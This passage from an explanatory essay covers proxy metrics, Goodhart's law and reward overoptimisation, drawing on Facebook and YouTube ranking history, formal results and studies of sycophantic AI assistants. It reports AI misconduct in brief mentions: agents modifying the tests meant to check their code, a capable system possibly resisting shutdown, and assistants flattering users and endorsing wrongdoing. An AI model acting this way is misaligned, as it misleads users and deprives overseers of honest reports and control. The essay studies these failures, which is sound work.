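The two purposes behind MSI came into conflict in 2020. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health posts that spring. Anna Stepanov, whose team worked on false and divisive content, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (quoted in Hagey and Horwitz).

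In this case, Facebook used MSI, which was meant to be a proxy for wellbeing, to decide whether to launch a change designed to protect people, even though its own survey had found no sign that MSI improved wellbeing. In the terms of the first section, MSI had entered as a proxy through the ranking formula and had also become a launch objective.

In August 2021, Facebook announced in *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) that some tests would put "less emphasis" on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. The company in fact removed those predictions from the ranking of civic posts altogether. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, which quotes a later *Wall Street Journal* report, says that people used Facebook less as a result and that the company accepted the decline. In surveys, people in the tests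 said they saw less content that they did not find valuable.

Late that year Zuckerberg and the board went further and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. This worked badly. Views of established news publishers fell more than views of less trusted ones, complaints about misinformation rose, and people gave less through Facebook's charity fundraisers. The share of US users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. Internal research suggested that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they already had, but disliked divisiveness and misinformation. A post's subject was therefore a poor proxy for what bothered people about it. According to The Washington Times (2023), an internal analysis described the cost of heavy demotion as "high and inefficient", and by summer 2022 the company had chosen a more gradual approach. It applied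 the lower weights on comments and shares worldwide that July, and in 2023 said it was giving more weight to surveys about whether posts were informative or worth people's time.

Meta then partly reversed this policy. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that in January 2025 Meta decided to show more political posts from accounts that people follow, and to choose them using explicit signals such as likes and implicit ones such as views. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, says the company will treat political posts more like other content. Meta's surveys on political posts had supported the lower weights, so the reversal seems unlikely to be a response to them.

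Meta still uses the wording of its 2018 goal, but more loosely. As of March 2026, it listed the chance that a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post among its most frequently used predictions. It defined this as some combination of commenting, liking, reacting, sharing "and/or spending time viewing it". In 2017, Facebook's researchers would have called time spent viewing a post passive use. Meta now ranks posts lower when it predicts that they will get angry reactions.

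### YouTube from clicks to watch time to surveys

Until 2012, YouTube recommended the videos people were most likely to click. A click shows only that the title and picture were attractive, so YouTube switched to a combination of clicks and watch time, assuming that people keep watching videos they like. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell in the short term but that more people kept using the site in the long term.

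Watch time had its own problems. In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values*, Edwin Chen, a former engineer at YouTube and Facebook, recalls that it led to "longer videos for the sake of longer videos". For example, if Nina, the bus driver, watches all five minutes of the puncture clip she searched for, it adds five minutes of watch time. A twelve-minute version that holds back the crucial step until the ninth minute adds nine, though it helps her no more and wastes four minutes of her evening. Chen also remembers racy thumbnails, and asks why there were no dashboards to track the products' broader goals.

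From around 2015, YouTube added "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" metrics to its formula. It surveyed people about videos they had watched and used predicted survey answers to rank videos. It also trained models to recognise tabloid-style videos and authoritative ones. Stray notes that between 2012 and 2016 the company was aiming for a billion hours of watch time a day. It judged its overall success by watch time, even though the surveys helped to decide which videos it recommended.

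A later change was unusual because it focused on heavy viewers rather than the average viewer. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2021 paper on reducing how much "unhealthy" content YouTube recommended to the 5% of users who saw the most of it. If a type of video mainly harms people who watch a lot of it, an average over all users could hide most of the benefit of such a change. However, the metric still measured what people watched rather than how it affected them.

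There is therefore less evidence about wellbeing from YouTube than from Facebook. Satisfaction with a video is closer to a benefit than a click is, but Nina could give five stars to every sketch she watched until 2 a.m. and still regret staying up. By 2023 YouTube was also asking people about their experience of the site over a whole day, which might capture some of that regret if it asked her the next morning. YouTube has disclosed what kinds of signals it uses but, unlike X, has not disclosed the weight of each.

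### When the result depends on the date

Several of these changes looked like mistakes at first and successes later, or the reverse. Cunningham and colleagues collect the following results:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | Fewer clicks | More people keep using the site |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
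| Facebook removes quality terms for a test group | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook gives a test group a roughly chronological feed in 2018 | Time spent down 3% after ten days | Time spent still falling when the test ended |

A simple invented model shows how a reversal can happen. Total watch time is the number of visits multiplied by the minutes per visit. Suppose that demoting trashy videos immediately cuts the minutes per visit by 1%, because some people no longer come across a video they can't resist, but that visits then rise by 0.7% a month as people learn that the site is worth opening. Total watch time is down by about 0.5% after three weeks, back to its starting level after about six weeks, and up by about 1.1% after three months. The loss comes first because the software changes overnight, while people take weeks to change their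 habits. John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, which Stray quotes, gives a similar explanation for YouTube's recovery: "people sought out more satisfying content".

Removing Facebook's quality terms ran the same process backwards, probably because the extra clickbait raised activity at once and put people off only gradually.

Early results do not always reverse with time. In Facebook's chronological test, the early loss grew. A company therefore can't assume that an early loss will reverse, and can find out only by keeping the test running. It also can't use one duration for every test. The YouTube result took somewhere between three weeks and three months to change sign, and the Facebook result that did reverse took somewhere between one month and two years.

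These reversals show that a company can sometimes improve quality and make more money by being patient. But the later figures still measure activity. They correct for mistakes that make people visit less, such as disappointing clickbait, but if a feed gives someone a habit she regrets and can't break, her visits will keep rising. In Nina's case, a two-year test of watch time would make the late-night comedy look even better than a two-week test would.

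## How far a proxy can be optimised before it misleads

Watch time was a better metric for YouTube than clicks, but once it became the target, people made longer videos for the sake of length. Central banks had the same problem in the early 1970s. Thomas and Uminsky recount that several of them tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975, and people now usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording is slightly too strong, because many proxies keep working for a while after they become targets. How long they last depends on why the proxy was correlated with the outcome and on how strongly the system optimises the proxy.

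### Four versions of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four versions of Goodhart's law, which Thomas and Uminsky summarise. The imaginary app whose owners want users to be less lonely could be affected by all four.

*Regressional.* A proxy is the outcome plus some error, so choosing the highest score also means choosing a lucky error. Suppose the owners test twenty new feeds, none of which affects loneliness, and launch the one with the best score. Chance alone will make the winner look about 1.9 standard errors better than average. If the feeds do differ but half the variation in their scores is noise, the owners should expect about half of the winner's apparent advantage to be real. This leads to disappointment rather than harm, since the feed with the best score is still the best guess.

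*Extremal* failure occurs when the proxy tracks the outcome in the ordinary range but not far outside it. Going from no messages a week to ten probably makes a lonely person less lonely, but someone who exchanges 2,000 a week may have little time to see anybody. Data from ordinary users would not reveal this, because so few of them exchange that many. Essay-grading software has a similar weakness. Long words are a fair sign of a good essay when a person writes it, but Thomas and Uminsky report that gibberish also scores well when a program strings long words together at random.

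A *causal* failure occurs when the proxy correlates with the outcome but does not produce it. People with many friends get many birthday greetings, so greetings predict low loneliness. If the app starts sending greetings automatically in friends' names, greetings will rise but nobody will be less lonely. The heart drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients are another example.

In the adversarial case, people whose success depends on the proxy find ways to raise it. When England set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals tried to meet them by making patients queue in ambulances, or by moving stretchers into hallways and counting them as beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been.

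More data helps with regressional errors but does little about the adversarial kind, and only an experiment can reliably expose the causal kind.

A closely related mistake is to reward a means as well as the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example in which a small reward for an intermediate step keeps the system at that step forever. In an invented version, the app earns 100 points when a group of friends has dinner together and 5 for each day they spend discussing when to meet. After a dinner, the friends don't get in touch for 30 days. A cycle of one day of planning, one day for the dinner and 30 quiet days earns 105 points, or about 3.3 a day. Endless discussion earns 5 a day, so an app that maximised its average daily score would prevent the friends from settling on a date.

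### A proxy that helps and then harms

The same proxy can improve results under mild optimisation and ruin them under strong optimisation. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example in which an AI assistant has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model gives it before training | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
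|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 0.6 times an answer's quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, such as flattery. This looks like an excellent proxy because its correlation with quality is 0.88 across the answers the model gives before training, compared with about 0.2 for a typical platform's survey predictions.

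The developer now trains the model to maximise the proxy score minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. Gans shows that the best model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. A smaller λ weakens the penalty, so the model is optimised more strongly for the proxy.

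| λ | A | B | C | Mean proxy score | Mean quality | Correlation of proxy and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 | −1.00 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | −1.00 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 | – |

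Quality rises at first because the proxy correctly scores A well above B. The gap is 0.14, so at λ = 0.05 training multiplies the frequency of A relative to B by e^(0.14/0.05), or about 16. C scores only 0.02 more than A, so its frequency relative to A grows by a factor of only about 1.5. Mild optimisation therefore removes most of the mediocre answer, B, while the bad answer, C, stays rare.

Quality falls later because B has gone, leaving only A and C, and the proxy scores C above A even though A is better. At λ = 0.005, the same lead of 0.02 multiplies C's frequency relative to A by e⁴, or about 55, which outweighs C having been 24.5 times rarer than A. Quality peaks at about 0.862 when λ is near 0.035, and once λ drops below about 0.008 the trained model is worse than the untrained one.

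The last column helps explain where quality peaks. As 1/λ increases, mean quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and quality among the model's current answers. Covariance has the same sign as correlation, so mean quality rises while the correlation is positive and peaks when it reaches zero. The original correlation of 0.88 was accurate for the mix of answers the model gave before training, but training changed that mix.

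Gans chose these numbers to make the point, and small changes to them can change the result. If C had scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, unlimited optimisation would have led to A. Making C a hundred times rarer would have delayed the failure without preventing it, because quality at λ = 0.005 would have been 0.89 instead of 0.55, but the limit would still have been 0.4.

### What the tails of the error decide

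C causes trouble because its error is large compared with the real differences between good answers. More generally, the outcome of strong optimisation depends on how common very large errors are in the proxy.

Suppose a post's proxy score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The best estimate of a post's true value is then half its score, however high the score is. Selecting for higher scores therefore keeps finding better posts indefinitely.

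Now suppose that the model scores most posts without error but scores one in a thousand 10 SD too high. These overrated posts are of average value. The proxy's correlation with true value is 0.95, and showing the top 1% of posts works well, with an average gain of 2.4 SD against 2.7 for a perfect proxy. But the top 0.1% consists almost entirely of overrated posts, so the gain there is zero. In this example, even stricter selection would start to help again, because no error exceeds 10 SD. When errors have a heavy tail, there are always larger and rarer ones further out, so the gain shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter and doesn't recover, unless true value has an even heavier tail. In that case, the highest scores mostly reflect real merit.

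Optimising a proxy does harm if the posts it overrates most also tend to have low value. If those posts are 1 SD worse than average, the proxy's top 1% is still a good selection, but its top 0.1% is 1 SD worse than a random selection. This seems common on real platforms, since people who try to fool a ranking model often post little of value.

An engineer would like to know what a proxy's extreme errors look like, but ordinary data contain the least information about those errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It also argues that strong optimisation plausibly leads to harm by default, and it calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The first conclusion is convincing, but it does not imply that harm is the default. Not knowing what kind of error a proxy has is no evidence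 that it has the worst kind, and a company can watch for the breaking point as it optimises. However, watching only works if the damage builds up slowly and people can reverse it, and Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about systems that would resist correction.

### Objectives that leave something out

Some proxies fail because they omit part of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, all of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine keeps raising a fixed proxy, which depends on only some of these attributes, until the proxy can rise no further.

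They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Their own example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers leave out diversity and wellbeing, which are harder to measure. With an invented starting point, optimisation could go like this:

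| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers would be right to celebrate at the midway point, and nothing in the proxy would tell them to stop there.

In their main theorem, which is stronger, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation will eventually push total value below any given level, however low, as long as an attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. The theorem requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable.

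Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because omitted attributes may have a minimum that stops the damage early. If each attribute of the feed above had started at 3, for a total of 12, the same optimisation would have raised the total to 14.1 and left people better off. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, yet proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

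Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state of the world contains more than the minimum of some omitted attribute. It implies that optimising the proxy will not reach the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if losing some omitted attribute completely would be worse than the present, whatever else improved. It implies that optimisation will eventually make things worse than they are now. A feed with zero wellbeing can have a total of at most 17.3, so Actual Balance holds for the feed that starts at 18.8 but not for the one that starts at 12.

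Actual Balance is easier to apply than compactness, because people can judge it without a theory of everything they value. Nina, the bus driver who watches videos until 2 a.m., would surely agree that no amount of comedy could make up for never sleeping. But Neth's results still concern the long run and do not establish how soon the decline begins. A real feed may also never get that far, since Nina would lose her job or delete the app well before she stopped sleeping entirely.

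### Objectives that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can agree with human values nearly everywhere and still be a much worse target than the values themselves. In one of its examples, a system controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting in which two trains collide, 0. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the collision a 1, a system that maximises it will crash the trains. With a million possible states, a single mistake of this kind would be enough to cause such a failure, even though the proxy was right about 99.9999% of them.

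A metric that includes everything people care about can still mislead if it weights those things wrongly. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective trades them off at the wrong rate, the highest-scoring plan may be to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

These results show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Even so, the results count against the common practice of checking an objective by its average agreement with people's judgements on test cases. High average agreement is weak evidence of what a strong optimiser will do, because the optimiser picks whichever case scores highest, and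 that may be one of the few the proxy gets wrong.

Another approach is to ask how much information a safe objective would need to contain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider objectives that judge a system only by its results, and prove a lower bound:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

Here v is the lowest acceptable value on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is roughly the value that a capable system would achieve by pursuing a random objective. Each outcome has some chance that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. A small p increases the requirement because most outcomes the designer approves of will turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

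With v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, roughly the text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding system might take terabytes, and that the system might need millions or billions of outcomes. The gap between 4 million bits and a million terabytes comes entirely from the inputs, which nobody has measured.

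The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the system can't infer anything about other outcomes from learning that one is terrible. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups are still independent. Human values are much more regular. Someone who knows that loneliness is bad in Leeds can be fairly sure that it is bad in Lima. The theorem therefore describes a real difficulty but probably exaggerates it.

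Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, optimising some proxy to some moderate level improves on doing nothing, however little information the designer can supply. Gans's three answers follow this pattern, since training helped until λ became too small.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how proxies mislead when language models are optimised against them. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model picked the better answer from each pair, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

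They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the change in gold score was close to

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it was close to

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how useful the proxy is at the start and β how quickly it goes wrong. Both changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so the researchers could predict roughly how a larger one would behave. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

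With best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to a gain of 1.00 from choosing the best of about 150 answers. Most of that gain would come early, since choosing from only 10 answers would give 0.83. Going somewhat past the peak would reduce the gain only slightly, to 0.95 with 1,000 answers, and the gain would not disappear until n reached about 24 million.

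The exact coefficients are mostly of historical interest, because the models were small by today's standards and the "true" quality was another model's score. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that training several reward models and combining their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest, greatly reduced over-optimisation. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found similar declines even in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

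In the 2022 experiments, the drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, cites later work by Thomas Kwa and colleagues on cases in which a drift penalty does not prevent severe failure. Smooth curves are a poor guide to systems that can interfere with their own scoring, because an agent that discovers how to do this can go from useful to useless in one step. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of AI agents that modified the tests meant to check their code.

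### Signs that a proxy is failing

The clearest sign that a proxy has begun to mislead is that it keeps rising while a separate measure of the same outcome levels off or falls. The survey of English emergency patients revealed the problem with waiting times because the hospitals' targets did not depend on it. A company similarly needs a *held-out* measure, which it does not use for ranking, training or bonuses. The proxy alone would give little warning. In Gans's example, about 70% of the rise in the proxy score has happened by λ = 0.05, when quality is close to its best. During the remaining 30%, which looks like steady progress, quality falls from 0.86 to 0.40.

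A team can get an earlier warning by regularly checking the correlation between the proxy and the held-out measure among the items the system currently selects. The check needs current data because old data describe items the system no longer shows. Some decline is normal and harmless, since high-scoring items vary less than items overall. In the example, the correlation had already dropped to 0.35 while quality was still rising. The danger begins when the correlation falls below zero, because higher scores then mean lower quality.

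A platform's proxy can also weaken because content creators adapt to it. Gao, Su and colleagues simulated this with documents that an AI model ranked in response to users' queries. In each round, software identified the five features that best distinguished the top-ranked tenth of documents. A second AI model then rewrote about 29% of the others to have more of those features, and a third judged quality independently.

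After 20 rounds, the correlation between a document having the winning features and its quality had fallen in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average. The fall was larger than when the software rewrote documents towards random targets, so rewriting alone does not explain it. Average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in one. A company that only checked whether its content was getting worse would therefore have missed that its ranking had become less accurate at separating good documents from bad ones. The falls were modest, and real publishers may adapt more slowly or more cleverly than this simulation assumes.

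### What the remedies cost

*Early stopping* means ending optimisation when the held-out measure stops improving. Neth favours a version called "chill optimization", in which people stop when things seem to be getting worse, look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to notice whether life is getting better or worse, not to measure everything that matters. Stopping early gives up the improvement that a better proxy would have allowed. In Gans's example, stopping at the best moment gives a quality of 0.862, while always giving answer A gives 0.9.

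Stopping optimisation at the right moment is harder for wellbeing than for answer quality, because detecting a small change in wellbeing takes a survey of many thousands of people. A company that runs such a survey twice a year and updates its ranking model every night will make about 180 updates between surveys. Neth adds that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep optimising, and that a capable AI system might resist being switched off.

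*Penalties for drifting from a baseline* keep the system close to behaviour that people already know. They help when bad results are rare in the baseline, as C was. But they also hold back good results that are unusual, and they preserve most of the faults in the baseline, such as those in last year's version of a feed.

Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model can make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose an assistant used to choose answers from a certain set once in a million times and now does so once in a thousand, and the reward model mistakenly gives those answers 10,000 extra points. The average score rises by 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The penalty's weight, λ, would have to be about 1,700 to cancel the gain, which would also prevent nearly all ordinary improvement. With a smaller λ, the proxy score still rises, even though 999 answers in 1,000 stay the same.

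*Quantilizers*, which both Cross and colleagues and Thomas and Uminsky discuss, limit optimisation differently, by choosing at random from, say, the top 10% of the baseline's outputs instead of always taking the best. No result can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the baseline. In Gans's example, the assistant would give C 20% of the time and A 80% of the time, for an average quality of 0.80. This is better than no training and much better than unlimited optimisation, but worse than a well-chosen λ. The guarantee also depends on how safe the baseline is. If the baseline produces a disaster once in a thousand times, a quantilizer could produce one up to once in a hundred times.

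*Changing the metric* addresses the problem more directly, because the decline in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model depends on the proxy staying fixed. They prove that people can keep improving the world by regularly rebuilding the proxy around the attributes that matter most at the time, provided the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. If the system can also hold the omitted attributes constant, the process leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. Neth's objection defeats the guarantee, but updating the metric can still help. A company that discovers its feed is making people sleep less can add a penalty for late-night use without being able to measure everything else.

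Using several metrics also makes them harder to game. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. But all seven may leave out the same important thing.

A metric is cheaper to change if the company has not built it into the model. When the goal is likely to change, Gans recommends keeping a broadly capable model and applying preferences afterwards, by generating several answers and selecting among them. The developer can then replace the selection rule without retraining the model, but has to pay for the extra answers to every question. Frequent changes to a metric make it hard to compare years. A company that replaces its loneliness proxy every year can't use it to tell whether people are less lonely than they were three years ago, so it needs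 at least one survey question that it asks every year and never uses as a target.

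## Choosing a metric for AI assistants

Developers usually train AI assistants on people's approval of the answer they have just read. This works well when people can check the answer immediately, for example by running code or judging whether an explanation was clear. But Anderson and colleagues point out that people increasingly ask assistants about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband can say right away whether she liked the answer, but she may not know for years whether the advice was good.

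In the meantime she will probably prefer an answer that takes her side. Training on approval therefore encourages *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them without justification.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

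OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

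Changes to a reward that pass individually can still fail when combined. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer earns more total reward once approval has more than a third of the weight. Suppose three changes each move 15% of the total weight from the main signal to approval. Any one of them alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.755 to 0.645. All three together give approval 45% of the weight, which puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.735 to 0.665.

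OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |
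| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour feels right | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk. A few testers felt uneasy about the update, but its metrics were good, and OpenAI launched it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check because it counted the same thumbs-up as the new reward signal, so it was not a held-out measure. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval or on a fixed set of questions, and it was also the only evidence that was not quantified. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

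### How often assistants take the user's side

OpenAI noticed this update within days because the flattery was blatant. Milder sycophancy was common in the models that companies kept in use. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often.

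One test in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posters who had lost the vote, but the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault. Another test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as deceiving someone. Of the replies that clearly took a position, 47% endorsed the behaviour.

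In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, so they probably reflect American norms, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They may also be blunter than a friend's. The exact figure of 49% therefore matters less than the 51%, since an adviser who sides with half of the people whom nearly everyone else considers wrong gives them little information.

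### Better ratings, worse effects

Cheng and colleagues then tested what such answers do to people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the assistant to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the other version:

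| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. These results are the most direct evidence that higher approval can accompany worse outcomes. A developer who trained a reward model on their quality ratings would teach the assistant to give the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

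The study does not show that using an assistant is worse than using none, because every participant saw an AI's response. Some of the difference may also come from the non-sycophantic version persuading people they were wrong, rather than from flattery persuading them they were right. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a single conversation about a conflict. Among 1,099 people, they found no increase in blame towards the other person and no decrease in seeing that person's point of view.

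In their main experiment, which studied longer use, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic group felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But by the end they were less satisfied with their contact with other people than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD). The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as close friends and family.

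The probable reason is that people compared others with the assistant. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. They spent as much time with others as before, so they had not withdrawn.

The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. They also chose topics on which uncritical support is most likely to do harm, so ordinary use might have less effect. Still, a company could miss the harm if it relied on ratings after each conversation, which favoured the sycophantic assistant, or on measures of mood over the three weeks, which did not distinguish it from the others. The loss appeared only in answers to a question about the rest of people's lives.

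Giving people a choice may not solve the problem. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

### Advice that people follow without feeling better

An honest assistant could also fail to help. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by researchers mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They recruited 2,302 people to match the UK population and asked them to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said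 they had followed the advice. For high-stakes advice, the figure was still above 60%.

The researchers combined about ten questionnaires, including ones on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with little difference between topics.

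People who followed the advice felt better than those who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something tend both to take advice and to feel better anyway. Giving GPT-4o personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and slightly improved wellbeing at the follow-up compared with advice without those details. The personalized advice still improved wellbeing no more than the chat about hobbies.

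A single 20-minute conversation is a mild treatment, and few things that short would improve someone's life. The control group also used an assistant, so the trial cannot show whether talking to one is better than not doing so. The trial does show that the share of people who act on advice is weak evidence of whether the advice helped, although a developer might reasonably take it as a sign of usefulness.

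Expert ratings of advice are similarly limited because they don't measure what happened to anyone who took it. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), for example, experts compared AI advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit and preferred the AI's, including for effectiveness and warmth. They also rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT over a longer period. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises two studies, one of which used software to search nearly 40 million interactions for signs of emotional engagement, such as affection or requests for support. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) adds that the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional engagement was rare and concentrated in a small group of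 heavy users of voice mode, who were also more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

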